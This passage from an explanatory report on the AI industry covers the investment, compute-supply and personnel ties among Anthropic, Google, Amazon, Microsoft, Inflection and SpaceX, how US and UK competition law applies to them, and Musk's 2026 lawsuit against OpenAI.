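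Other early backers belonged to the same circle. Bankman-Fried was one of the movement's best-known supporters, and Moskovitz was its largest donor through Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. When Open Philanthropy gave money to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that its head, Holden Karnofsky, was engaged to Daniela Amodei. Anthropic's first funding came largely from people who shared convictions and, in some cases, already knew the founders well. These ties are better evidence of a tight-knit group than the report about Hassabis's shares.

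Early investment in Anthropic is not evidence of control over the company. Tallinn led the first round but declined a board seat. He argued instead for Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, who shared his worries and took the seat. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had co-founded, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Anthropic did not sign, and Clark said it had a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn, who had feared from the start that a new lab would add to the competition, told Semafor that his "Plan A failed". An angel investor with a small stake would probably not have had more influence than Tallinn did.

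Bankman-Fried, who was in the founders' circle, lost his influence even sooner. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and its creditors later sold its large stake in Anthropic (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic*).

By the summer of 2022 Anthropic had a working chatbot, Claude, which Amodei kept private partly because he feared that releasing it would push other labs to hurry. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and the race that Amodei had hoped to avoid began. His ties to OpenAI's leaders, with whom he had worked until two years earlier, did not prevent it, and there is no sign that the companies had discussed what each would release.

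### Where Hassabis's investment could fit

No published record gives the date of Hassabis's investment. He may well have invested in the first round, since Anthropic's announcement ended its list of backers with "and others". He could also have invested a few months earlier, when the founders had just left OpenAI, because angels often provide a company's first money. The second round seems less likely because its announcement appears to list every investor and does not include him, although companies can leave out small investors. A venture firm led the third round, and few people would have called a new shareholder an angel by then. He might also have bought shares from an existing holder at any time.

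Hassabis could have come to the deal through at least two people. He already knew Amodei, and Tallinn had invested in DeepMind and served on its board. There is no account of either man bringing him in. Reuters did not include Hassabis in its October 2026 list of Anthropic's key investors, but the list covered mainly large funds and companies, so his absence is weak evidence of whether or when he invested.

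The value of the stake would depend heavily on the date of the investment. PitchBook valued Anthropic at $461 million at its first round, The Straits Times reported. At that valuation, $100,000 would have bought about 0.022 percent of the company. If five later rounds had each diluted the holding by 15 percent, it would have shrunk to just under 0.01 percent, worth about $87 million at the May 2026 valuation of $900 billion. By March 2025 investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion, and the same $100,000 would have bought less than a hundredth as large a share.

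An early purchase of Anthropic shares would look like less of a conflict of interest than a late one. In 2021 Anthropic was a small research company with no products, and it competed with DeepMind mainly for researchers and scientific reputation. After it introduced Claude in March 2023, anyone who bought its shares was investing in a commercial rival of Google.

### Suleyman, Inflection and Microsoft

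Suleyman left DeepMind for an AI policy post at Google at the end of 2019, then moved in early 2022 to the venture capital firm Greylock, where Hoffman was a partner. Soon afterwards he founded Inflection AI with Hoffman and Karén Simonyan, a former DeepMind researcher. The company built a chatbot called Pi, which he intended as a friendly personal companion. In June 2023 Inflection raised $1.3 billion from Microsoft, the chipmaker Nvidia, Hoffman, Gates and Schmidt. Hassabis was also an angel investor in the company, according to the Financial Times.

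Less than a year later, Microsoft hired Inflection's leaders and licensed its technology without buying the company, an arrangement known as a hire-and-license deal.

On 19 March 2024 Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Suleyman would lead a new division called Microsoft AI, with Simonyan as its chief scientist. Most of Inflection's roughly 70 employees went with them. The division took charge of the Bing search engine, the Edge browser and Microsoft's consumer AI products, including the Copilot assistant.

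Reuters reported that week, citing an unnamed source, that Microsoft had also agreed to pay Inflection about $650 million. According to Bloomberg, about $620 million was for a licence to Inflection's technology and $30 million was for a promise not to sue over the hiring. The licence was non-exclusive, so Inflection could sell the same rights to others. Microsoft already had access to OpenAI's models, which were at least as good, so it probably wanted the people most. The payment comes to about $9 million for each of 70 employees.

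Inflection used the money from Microsoft to give its investors a modest profit, and they kept their shares. If the payout reached angel investors, some of it went to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

Inflection kept its models and Pi and had a new chief executive, Sean White, but most of the people who had built the models and Pi were gone. It stopped competing for consumers and began selling AI systems to businesses. The departing staff could start work at Microsoft at once, although regulators later examined the arrangement. In an ordinary acquisition, Microsoft would have bought out the shareholders and probably needed approval from competition authorities before closing the deal.

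Hoffman co-founded Inflection and sat on its board as well as Microsoft's, which gave him a formal voice in both companies. This is an interlocking directorate, in which one person is a director or officer of two companies at once. The deal may still have been fair, and Nadella had his own reasons to want Suleyman. Hoffman is not among the five men in Semafor's account.

Suleyman had far more money and many more users at Microsoft than at Inflection, but less independence. In March 2026 Nadella put Jacob Andreou, who had joined Microsoft only a year before, in charge of Copilot. *The 33-year-old executive Satya Nadella is trusting to save Microsoft’s AI strategy* (Herrera, 2026) describes how Andreou merged the consumer and business teams. The change took the consumer version away from Suleyman and left him to concentrate on building Microsoft's own models. Copilot had been struggling, with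 only about 4.5 percent of Microsoft 365's 450 million customers paying for its features and the free version far behind ChatGPT.

Suleyman was still CEO of Microsoft AI in May 2026, according to Semafor, and he is not known to have left by December. His friendships with Hassabis, Altman and Amodei evidently did not help him keep control of Copilot, because that decision was Nadella's to make.

### The companies of former DeepMind staff

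Inflection was one of many start-ups with roots in DeepMind. The Financial Times counted more than a dozen, using data from PitchBook and Dealroom, and reported that they had raised at least $14 billion since 2021. It did not publish a full list or explain how it chose the companies, and some of those it named fit the description poorly.

Isomorphic Labs is the weakest fit for a list of companies founded by former colleagues. Hassabis founded it in 2021 to use AI in drug discovery, and he continued to run DeepMind at the same time. It belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, so its success would strengthen the company that already owned DeepMind. Including it could greatly distort the funding total, because Isomorphic and Ineffable Intelligence had together raised more than $3 billion in the month before the article, roughly a fifth of that total.

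Several other companies have connections to DeepMind, most of them partial. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French company Mistral, came from DeepMind, but his two co-founders came from Meta. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, has one founder from DeepMind and one who practised law, and OpenAI's start-up fund was among its first investors. LeCun, whose company is AMI Labs, had built Facebook's AI lab, so the company's claim to be a DeepMind start-up must rest on one of his colleagues. Reflection AI has a much clearer connection, since both of its founders had been DeepMind researchers.

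The 2023 merger of Google's research teams put former Google Brain staff under Hassabis, which complicates the count further. Someone who had spent a career at Brain and left a year after the merger could count as a former Google DeepMind employee. But a count of founders misses people who leave to take ordinary jobs. At Cusp.ai, which searches for new materials, about one in three employees had worked at DeepMind or Isomorphic, but none of the founders had.

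No evidence shows that Hassabis directs any of the companies on the list apart from Isomorphic, which he ran. His investments in Inflection and Ineffable, and Clifford's remark about how easily his protégés raise money, do support the view that these companies extend his influence. Collins told the Financial Times that DeepMind had been "a proof point and a source of inspiration" for the cluster of AI companies around King's Cross in London, but he was describing an example that others followed, and a founder can admire DeepMind while trying to take its customers.

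Some investors have ties to more of these companies than Hassabis does. Schmidt backed Anthropic, Mistral, Reflection AI and AMI Labs. Midha, who helped Anthropic raise its first funding, sits on Mistral's board. Such investors can hear about several competitors' plans and introduce founders to one another without controlling any of the companies.

The start-ups' ownership better supports the opposite view, that they weaken the hold of a few labs. Mistral and Reflection AI have their own managers and shareholders, and both set out to build open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines Lab in 2025.

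New companies do not necessarily reach the frontier. The $14 billion that the Financial Times counted is about a fifth of the $65 billion that Anthropic raised in a single round in May 2026. Inflection had $1.3 billion and a famous founder but stopped being a serious competitor within two years. Anthropic is the main exception. Seven close colleagues left OpenAI and created another centre of power, a company that investors valued above OpenAI by May 2026. To get there, Anthropic took billions of dollars from Amazon and Google and came to depend on their computers.

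## Rival companies as investors and suppliers, 2023 to spring 2026

Google first invested in Anthropic in 2023, paying $300 million for about 10 percent of the company, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's news summary. By early 2026 it had put in more than $3 billion and owned about 14 percent, and that spring it promised up to $40 billion more. Hassabis's personal stake was almost certainly tiny by comparison. Google could also supply the computers Anthropic needs to train and run its models, which no angel investor can do.

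Amazon invested even more in Anthropic in the early years. It put in about $8 billion in instalments from 2023, as Fortune (2026) reported. In spring 2026 it invested another $5 billion and committed up to $20 billion more. Microsoft and Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion and up to $10 billion respectively.

Microsoft was already OpenAI's main corporate backer. It invested $1 billion in 2019 and announced a further investment, reportedly $10 billion, in January 2023. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft received about 27 percent of the new for-profit company. OpenAI also committed to buy $250 billion of computing from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). Microsoft now owned part of two competing labs while Suleyman worked on Microsoft's own models.

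The table compares what each investor put in or promised with what the lab agreed to buy. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists Anthropic's minimum purchases under the contracts as of November 2026, after several amendments.

| Investor | Lab | Investment | Computing the lab agreed to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Anthropic | More than $3 billion by early 2026, then up to $40 billion | At least $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 |
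| Amazon | Anthropic | About $8 billion from 2023, then up to $25 billion | At least $110.0 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | Up to $5 billion | At least $44.9 billion, November 2026 to June 2033 |
| Nvidia | Anthropic | Up to $10 billion | Nvidia chips, through other companies' data centres |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | About 27 percent of the company after October 2025 | $250 billion |

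Google and Amazon hold non-voting shares in Anthropic. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the owners of this class as mainly "strategic business partners". When the company listed in November 2026, Amazon owned 14.6 percent and Google 13.4 percent (Lichtenberg, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, 2026). Amazon also held Anthropic debt that can convert into shares, and full conversion would raise its stake to 23.6 percent, still non-voting.

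### The $40 billion and the $200 billion

In his article on Hassabis's stake, Jones mentioned a reported Google investment of up to $40 billion in Anthropic and a reported $200 billion that Anthropic would spend on Google's cloud. Company documents confirm the investment figure but not the spending figure.

Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026), citing Anthropic, reported that Google would invest $10 billion in cash at a $350 billion valuation, and a further $30 billion if Anthropic met performance targets. The quarterly report of Google's parent company, Alphabet (2026), lists a planned private investment with the same structure, with $10.0 billion committed and $30.0 billion dependent on operational and financial milestones through 2030.

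Alphabet did not name the company, but the match is too close to be a coincidence. Such omissions are common. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found that both sides named the relationship in only four of eighteen cases.

Anthropic's prospectus names Google, though the sums look different at first. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google bought about $10 billion of shares under an agreement signed in March 2026 and that Anthropic could request up to $20 billion more, for a total of $30 billion. Google probably paid the other $10 billion in May, when Anthropic's $65 billion funding round included $15 billion that large cloud companies had already promised. Anthropic (2026) announced that $5 billion of this came from Amazon, which leaves $10 billion. Lichtenberg's estimate that Google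 had invested about $23 billion before the listing is consistent with this, since it equals the original $3 billion plus two payments of $10 billion.

The $200 billion figure comes from a single unnamed person who spoke to the technology news site The Information, according to Reuters' *Anthropic commits to $200B Google cloud deal with chip capacity* (2026). The contract would reportedly run for five years. The Decoder's *Anthropic commits $200 billion to Google Cloud over five years* reports that neither company gave a price when they announced the deal. Anthropic's (2026) announcement on 6 April mentioned only "multiple gigawatts" of capacity using TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs.

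The Information added that the contract made up more than 40 percent of Google's cloud backlog, the contracted revenue that Google has not yet earned. Alphabet (2026) told investors that this backlog exceeded $460 billion, and $200 billion would be about 43 percent of it. This match is weak support for the $200 billion figure, because The Information may have calculated its percentage from these two numbers.

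Anthropic's first public filing listed a minimum of about $114.5 billion owed to Google over just over seven years, and later amendments raised it to $121.3 billion. Anthropic also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for further TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031, with Google as one of several providers. The reported $200 billion may combine parts of both. Zinner points out that the filing does not show whether the two sets of figures cover the same agreements. It is safest to conclude that Anthropic owes Google at least $121.3 billion and may well spend far more.

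### How the money returns to Google

Google first pays $10 billion for new shares, a little under 3 percent of Anthropic at the agreed valuation. Anthropic combines the cash with its revenue and money from other investors, and uses some of the total to rent Google's chips. Sean calculates that the minimum rent is about $16.5 billion a year if spread evenly. At that rate, Anthropic's payments to Google would reach $10 billion in just over seven months.

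Google can report both higher cloud sales and higher investment gains from Anthropic. It counts Anthropic's cloud payments as revenue but records its Anthropic shares as an asset, so buying them does not reduce its profit. If the shares rise in value, Google's profit rises too. Fortune (2026) reported that nearly half of Alphabet's $62.6 billion profit in the first quarter of 2026 came from revaluing its stakes in private companies, mainly Anthropic.

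Most of the rent must come from elsewhere, however. Even if Google invests the full $40 billion and Anthropic spends all of it on Google's computers, the minimum contract leaves $81.3 billion, about two-thirds, for customers and other investors to cover. Google also has to pay for chips, buildings and electricity. If those costs take up a fraction *c* of the contract, Google's cash surplus, in billions of dollars, is

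121.3 × (1 − *c*) − 40.

The surplus is positive only when *c* is below about 0.67. Google would own the shares in either case. Nobody outside the companies can work out the real result, because the prices are redacted in the published contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

Anthropic's agreement with Broadcom, which works with Google on the TPU capacity, is far more circular. Broadcom leases equipment to an Anthropic subsidiary and accepts up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes, a form of debt, in place of rent. Broadcom is therefore lending Anthropic the rent without handing over any cash, at 9 percent interest in normal conditions.

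These arrangements have an ordinary business purpose. Anthropic needed computers long before it had enough revenue to pay for them, and the suppliers wanted a large customer whose growth they could share in. But a fall in Anthropic's sales would hurt Google in two ways, through the value of its Anthropic shares and through its largest cloud contracts. Anthropic had nearly $17 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so by then it did not depend on its suppliers' investments to pay them.

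### Musk as a supplier

In May 2026 Anthropic also began renting computers from Musk's SpaceX, which had more capacity than it was using. SpaceX by then owned xAI, the developer of the Grok models. Anthropic announced that it would take all the computing power of Colossus 1, a data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. The two companies discussed putting data centres in orbit.

SpaceX disclosed the price of its computing deal with Anthropic in a filing for a share sale, which Willison (2026) quotes. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in the first two months, and either side could end the deal with 90 days' notice. The payments would total nearly $45 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). The filing became public on 20 May, one day after the Financial Times reported Hassabis's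 investment.

The deal is better evidence for Semafor's argument than the lawsuit Semafor cited. Musk was training Grok 5, a competitor to Claude, at a neighbouring data centre, Colossus II, yet he was willing to help Anthropic serve more customers. But a deal between companies does not require Musk and Amodei to be close. SpaceX stood to earn $15 billion a year from equipment it did not need for its own models, and Anthropic was short of computers.

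### What US competition law covers

Two provisions of the Clayton Act of 1914 bear on these ties. One of them, Section 8, bars most interlocking directorates, in which competitors share a director or officer, to keep that person from passing plans between the companies or helping them coordinate. A violation requires no proof of harm, but the law exempts small companies and small overlaps, for example when either company's competing sales are below about $5 million a year.

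Section 8 can change behaviour without a trial. In 2009 Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, left Apple's board while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US competition authorities, was examining his dual role. Microsoft gave up its nonvoting observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, when regulators were scrutinising the partnership. An observer can attend meetings and read board papers but is not a director, so it is uncertain whether Section 8 would have applied.

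Owning shares does not make anyone a director or officer. On the known facts, Hassabis held no position at Anthropic, so Section 8 did not apply to him. Hoffman is a harder case because he sat on the boards of Microsoft and Inflection, which both offered chatbots. But Inflection probably earned so little from its chatbot that the exemption for small overlaps would have covered him.

Section 7 prohibits buying shares or other assets if the effect "may be substantially to lessen competition" or to tend to create a monopoly, and it sets no minimum percentage. In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled against the chemical company du Pont over its 23 percent stake in General Motors, which bought paint and fabrics from du Pont. The Court found that the stake had helped du Pont win those orders, so even a minority stake can break the law when the shareholder is also a supplier.

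The law exempts passive investors, who buy shares solely as an investment and do not use them, by voting or otherwise, to substantially reduce competition. An angel investor with negligible voting power, no board seat and no special information would normally qualify.

Unlike an ordinary angel investor, Hassabis had a job that gave him influence over a competitor of the company he invested in. In theory, he could have helped Anthropic by making Google compete less hard. If his stake had grown to $87 million, as in the earlier example, a decision at Google that raised Anthropic's value by 1 percent would have added about $870,000 to it. That is a real incentive, but acting on it would have damaged the company he ran and his own reputation.

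To win a case under Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the authorities would need to show that Hassabis's purchase was likely to weaken competition between AI labs. The size of his stake makes that very hard, and no evidence suggests that he favoured Anthropic. Google's own rules apply more clearly. Its code of conduct warns employees to take care with personal investments in competitors and business partners, and Anthropic was both. Whether he told Google about the investment therefore matters more than whether it broke antitrust law.

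Google's own stake is a much more plausible target for Section 7. Google is a supplier, as du Pont was, and it also competes with the company whose shares it owns. The main difference is that Google's stake carries no votes, while du Pont's did. Section 7 still covers non-voting shares, but companies generally do not have to notify the authorities before buying them. Google could therefore increase its holding with much less scrutiny than if it had bought voting shares.

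### Official reviews

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI to hand over information about their partnerships. A year later, its staff reported that the cloud companies had received large shareholdings and rights to a share of revenue, and in some cases rights to be consulted or to limit the labs' dealings with others. The labs had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. The cloud companies could also gain access to sensitive technical and business information.

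The staff identified three ways this might harm competition. Other developers might find it harder to get computing power and skilled engineers, the labs might find it costly to change suppliers, and the cloud companies might learn things that their competitors could not. The report did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Lichtenberg reports that Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it opened the inquiry and has since left office, told Axios in November 2026 that the shareholdings created "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

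After winning its case over Google's monopoly in internet search, the US Justice Department proposed in November 2024 that Google be required to sell its AI investments, including its shares in Anthropic. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would harm its ability to raise money and compete. The department dropped the proposal in March 2025.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) in Britain looked at the same partnerships under its merger rules. It can review a deal that gives one company "material influence" over another, meaning the ability to affect its commercial policy, which is less than control. It also needs the companies to be large enough in Britain. The CMA reached different results for different reasons:

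| Deal | Date | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | Hiring the team and licensing the technology counted as a merger, but Inflection was too weak a competitor for it to harm competition substantially |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | No power to investigate, because Anthropic's British sales and the companies' combined market share were too small |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | No power to investigate, because Google had not gained material influence |
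| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | No power to investigate, because Microsoft had held material influence since 2019 and had not since moved to control |

The Inflection decision set the more important precedent, because it means a company cannot escape British merger control by hiring another company's team instead of buying the company. The Amazon decision did not settle how much influence Amazon had. The CMA did address Google's influence, but it did so when Google had invested only a few billion dollars, well before Anthropic agreed to rent more than $120 billion of Google's computers. Anthropic's sales have also grown greatly. A new review could therefore reach a different result, although Google still has no vote.

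No authority had forced Google or Amazon to give up its shares by the time Anthropic listed.

### How much leverage the ties give

Suppliers have the most power over Anthropic through the delivery of computers. Anthropic warned investors that the cloud companies might put their own needs first, or those of other labs in which they had invested. A delay of a few months could slow the training of a model or force Anthropic to limit how much its customers use Claude. Contracts reduce this risk but cannot remove it, because winning a lawsuit would not provide the missing computing capacity. Anthropic had announced about five gigawatts of future capacity with Google and Broadcom alone, and no other supplier could replace that quickly.

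The cloud companies also sell Claude to their own customers and keep a fee. According to Lichtenberg, these sales brought in 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. The sales let Google and Amazon, which sell competing models, see some of Anthropic's prices. That gives them a commercial advantage they can use quietly, without threatening anyone or breaking a contract. Anthropic described the resulting conflicts of interest as "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate".

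Google's and Amazon's funding gives them less leverage over Anthropic than it once did. Google can delay part of its promised funding if Anthropic misses revenue targets, and Amazon releases its money as Anthropic reaches computing milestones. In 2023 such conditions might have determined whether Anthropic could train its next model. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, more than six times the $20 billion Google had yet to provide under the terms Zinner describes.

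Anthropic also spreads its work across chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and sells Claude through all three of the largest cloud companies. If Google treated it badly, Anthropic could direct new spending to Amazon or Microsoft. OpenAI has diversified too, with contracts worth about $300 billion at Oracle, according to AIStockWire. But Anthropic cannot easily leave its existing contracts. It must pay the minimums whether or not it uses the computers, and it can end the agreements with Google and Amazon only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it.

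The suppliers also need Anthropic. By Sean's calculation, its minimum commitment to Amazon equals about 19 percent of Amazon's cloud backlog. Its commitment to Google equals roughly a quarter of the backlog that Alphabet reported in spring. If Google crippled Anthropic, it would endanger a large part of its future cloud revenue and the value of its own shares. Bargaining hard over prices and delivery dates would be more rational for Google than trying to destroy its competitor.

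Google and Amazon can therefore slow Anthropic down, learn about its business and take a share of its income, but they cannot choose its leaders or decide which models it releases. This is far more leverage than Hassabis could have had as an angel investor, and it is held mostly by people outside Semafor's group of five. Sundar Pichai at Google, Andy Jassy at Amazon and Nadella at Microsoft ran the companies that signed the contracts, while Hassabis worked for Google and Suleyman for Microsoft.

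Musk is the exception because he controls SpaceX. Under the terms disclosed in May, he could have taken back all of Colossus 1 with three months' notice. Anthropic later agreed to rent much more from SpaceX, for up to $120.5 billion in total, and under the new terms neither side could cancel before early 2027. After that, Musk could again withdraw the computers, but SpaceX would lose about $3 billion a month in rent.

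## Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman, 2024 to 2026

Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman on 18 May 2026, the same month his company SpaceX began renting computers to Anthropic. The verdict came one day before the Financial Times reported Hassabis's investment, which may be why Semafor discussed the two together. Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024, then filed a new suit in federal court that August. He had co-founded OpenAI but was by then also its competitor, having started xAI in 2023 after what Time (2026) describes as a dispute over control of OpenAI.

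### What Musk claimed

Musk's case rested on his early donations to OpenAI. Lawyers and reporters at the trial put these at $38 million. An earlier figure of $44 million covered 2016 to 2020 and may include the office rent he continued to pay. Charitable trust law requires anyone who accepts money for a specific charitable purpose to use it for that purpose. Musk said he gave the money for a nonprofit that would develop AI for everyone's benefit, and that Altman and Brockman broke this trust by moving OpenAI's technology and staff into a for-profit company, in which Microsoft invested $13 billion.

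His second claim, unjust enrichment, was that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had gained from his gifts and that it would be unfair to let them keep those gains. He had begun with 26 claims, but by the eve of the trial only these two remained against OpenAI, Fortune (2026) reported. He also accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting the breach of trust.

Some of Musk's best evidence dated from 2015. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026), Altman texted Musk to ask for $30 million over five years, and Musk replied that they should settle governance first because he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. Weeks later, Altman wrote that he planned a "pure play" nonprofit with a "crystal clear focus" on developing AI safely and distributing it widely. The exchange supports Musk's claim that he cared about OpenAI's purpose before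 he gave money, but it is weaker evidence of a promise that OpenAI would never set up a company. OpenAI's lawyers argued that his donations were not specific enough to create a trust.

### What he asked the court to order

Musk changed his demands three weeks before the trial. In January 2026 he had asked for one thing, the "disgorgement" (handing over) of wrongful gains. In a court filing, OpenAI (2026) put this at more than $100 billion, which the OpenAI nonprofit would pay to Musk himself. His expert witness, Paul Wazzan, calculated the gains as

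*V* × *n* × *m*,

where *V* is the value of the for-profit company, *n* is the nonprofit's share of it, and *m* is the part of the nonprofit's value that came from Musk's contributions. Defence lawyers at the trial valued the nonprofit's stake, which is *V* × *n*, at roughly $200 billion. At that value, *m* would have to be more than half to produce more than $100 billion. By OpenAI's own figures Musk gave less than a third of the early donations, so the calculation must have credited him with more than his cash, perhaps for recruiting or for lending his name. The result was more than 2,600 times what he had donated.

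On 7 April Musk told the court that any money should go to the OpenAI nonprofit instead. He also asked the judge to remove Altman from the nonprofit's board, remove Altman and Brockman as officers, and undo the October 2025 reorganisation. Under his proposal, OpenAI would have to honour its original commitments, and the court would keep authority over its future product releases, fundraising and corporate transactions.

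OpenAI called this a "legal ambush" and part of a publicity campaign. As the defendant, it is a weak source on Musk's motives, but it quoted the court record on the change. In March the judge had asked Musk's lawyer whether the remedy was identical for all the claims, and he had said it was. OpenAI also argued that Musk had no right to most of what he now wanted. California law lets only a director, a sufficient number of members or the attorney general ask a court to remove a nonprofit's director, and Musk was a former donor who had left the board years before.

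If Musk had won everything he asked for, a federal judge would have indefinitely supervised OpenAI, one of the leading labs, and Musk, the head of a competing lab, would have forced Altman out as chief executive.

News reports gave very different sums for the case. The figures below come from Fortune, OpenAI's filing, Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* and Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

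| Sum | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $97.4 billion | The offer that Musk and other investors made in February 2025 for the nonprofit's assets, which OpenAI rejected. It was never a claim for damages |
| More than $100 billion | The gains that Musk wanted the nonprofit to pay him, as of January 2026 |
| $134 billion | The alleged gains of all the defendants together |
| $150 billion | The damages Musk sought for charity, as Goldman reported on the day of the verdict |

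The $134 billion figure is probably higher than the January figure because it includes Microsoft's alleged gains, which Wazzan also estimated. The basis of the $150 billion figure is unclear.

### How OpenAI answered

Altman and OpenAI said that nobody had promised Musk that OpenAI would always be a nonprofit. They argued that he knew about the plans for a for-profit company and sued because he could not control it, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). In his opening statement, OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, argued that Musk had sued too late and was trying to harm a competitor: "It's too late now to gin up something to harm a competitor."

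OpenAI also used the defence of "unclean hands", under which a court may refuse to help someone who has behaved badly in the same matter. OpenAI argued that Musk had tried to hire away its employees to build a rival business.

OpenAI countersued in April 2025, accusing Musk of trying to harm the company through press statements, social media posts, legal claims and "a sham bid for OpenAI's assets", meaning the $97.4 billion offer. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled in August 2025 that Musk had to face these accusations (BNN Bloomberg, 2025), but they were not part of the 2026 trial.

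### Three weeks of testimony

The trial opened in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026. The jury heard more than 20 witnesses over 11 days. Musk testified first and spent three days on the stand. Altman, Brockman and Nadella followed, as did Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who described the OpenAI board's decision to dismiss Altman in 2023. Both had lost their board seats when he returned.

The evidence showed how closely the two sides' personal and business affairs had overlapped. Zilis, who had carried messages between Musk and OpenAI in its early years, had sat on OpenAI's board and was the mother of four of Musk's children. Altman also confided in her, asking in February 2023 whether he should praise Musk publicly, which he later did. The two men still had a trusted intermediary in the year Musk founded xAI, but Musk sued about a year later.

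Musk's lawyers presented evidence that Altman held stakes worth more than $1.65 billion in companies such as Helion Energy, which works on nuclear fusion, and the chipmaker Cerebras. These companies had since made deals with OpenAI worth billions of dollars. This is a more direct conflict of interest than anything known about Hassabis's shares in Anthropic, because Altman ran a company that did business with companies he partly owned. The evidence does not show that OpenAI got a bad price. Brockman, who had once written in his journal about how he might make a billion dollars, disclosed that his share of OpenAI was worth about $30 billion.

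The leaders had also competed for one another's staff and technology. Musk, whom OpenAI accused of poaching its employees, had earlier hired Sutskever away from Google. When Musk testified in Oakland, Savitt asked him whether xAI had used OpenAI's models to train its own model, Grok. This is called distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Musk said that AI companies generally did this and, when pressed for a yes or no, answered "Partly". Distillation connects labs, but it requires no agreement between them, and the lab that built the first model may well object.

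OpenAI's leaders had rejected both the 2018 proposal to attach the lab to Tesla, which Musk had endorsed, and Musk's 2025 bid. Altman testified that he and his co-founders had not wanted any one person to control AGI, however good that person's intentions. By the time of the trial, though, the nonprofit's and the company's boards were identical except for one member, according to Local News Matters. The nonprofit was supposed to check the company, and it is hard to see how nearly the same people could do that in earnest.

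The jury heard very little about the dangers of AI. Each side accused the other of not caring about safety, but Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped them from arguing the point at length and would not let the lawyers answer jurors' questions about it. She also barred Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher who testified for Musk, from telling the jury that AGI might cause human extinction. Out of the jury's hearing, she called the trial "a gigantic irony", because Musk was warning about OpenAI's for-profit structure while building a for-profit AI company himself.

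In closing arguments, Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, told the jury that the defendants could not win unless jurors trusted Altman. Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, replied that the documents and every other important witness supported Altman and that nothing supported Musk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

### The verdict

On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had filed both claims too late. The jury was advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers could have rejected its finding, but she accepted it at once and dismissed the claims. She said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding.

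Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and apparently two for unjust enrichment. He filed his federal complaint in August 2024, so the cut-off dates were in August 2021 and August 2022. He had to persuade the jury that he had neither known nor had reason to know of the alleged wrongs before those dates. He described three phases of growing suspicion, the last beginning around 2022, and said that Microsoft's $10 billion investment had finally convinced him. OpenAI answered that his direct donations had ended in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit company in 2019.

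OpenAI (2025) asked Gonzalez Rogers for summary judgment on this point, which would have ended the case without a trial. She refused in the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, published by FindLaw. She had also refused to dismiss the suit earlier. Each time she held that what Musk knew, and when, was a disputed fact for the jury, the Daily Journal reported.

Musk's history with OpenAI hurt him here. The Ringer (2026) pointed to old tweets, emails and term sheets as signs that he had felt betrayed years before the cut-off dates. An ordinary donor might have pleaded ignorance of OpenAI's finances, but Musk had discussed a for-profit company with its founders in 2017 and demanded control of it, so he could hardly claim that the idea surprised him.

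The jury did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust or enriched themselves unfairly. It also did not consider OpenAI's defence of unclean hands or whether Microsoft had aided a breach. The judge dismissed the claim against Microsoft because it depended on the charitable trust claim, which had failed. The Daily Journal describes this as a finding in Microsoft's favour, but Law360 and Local News Matters both report that the jury never considered what Microsoft had done.

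Musk complained that he had lost "on a calendar technicality". He was right that nobody had ruled on the merits. But he also said there was no question that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, and the verdict supports neither that claim nor OpenAI's claim that it stayed true to its mission. Time limits also serve a serious purpose, because they stop a claimant from waiting to see whether a venture becomes valuable before objecting to how others run it. OpenAI accused Musk of doing roughly that.

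### The appeal

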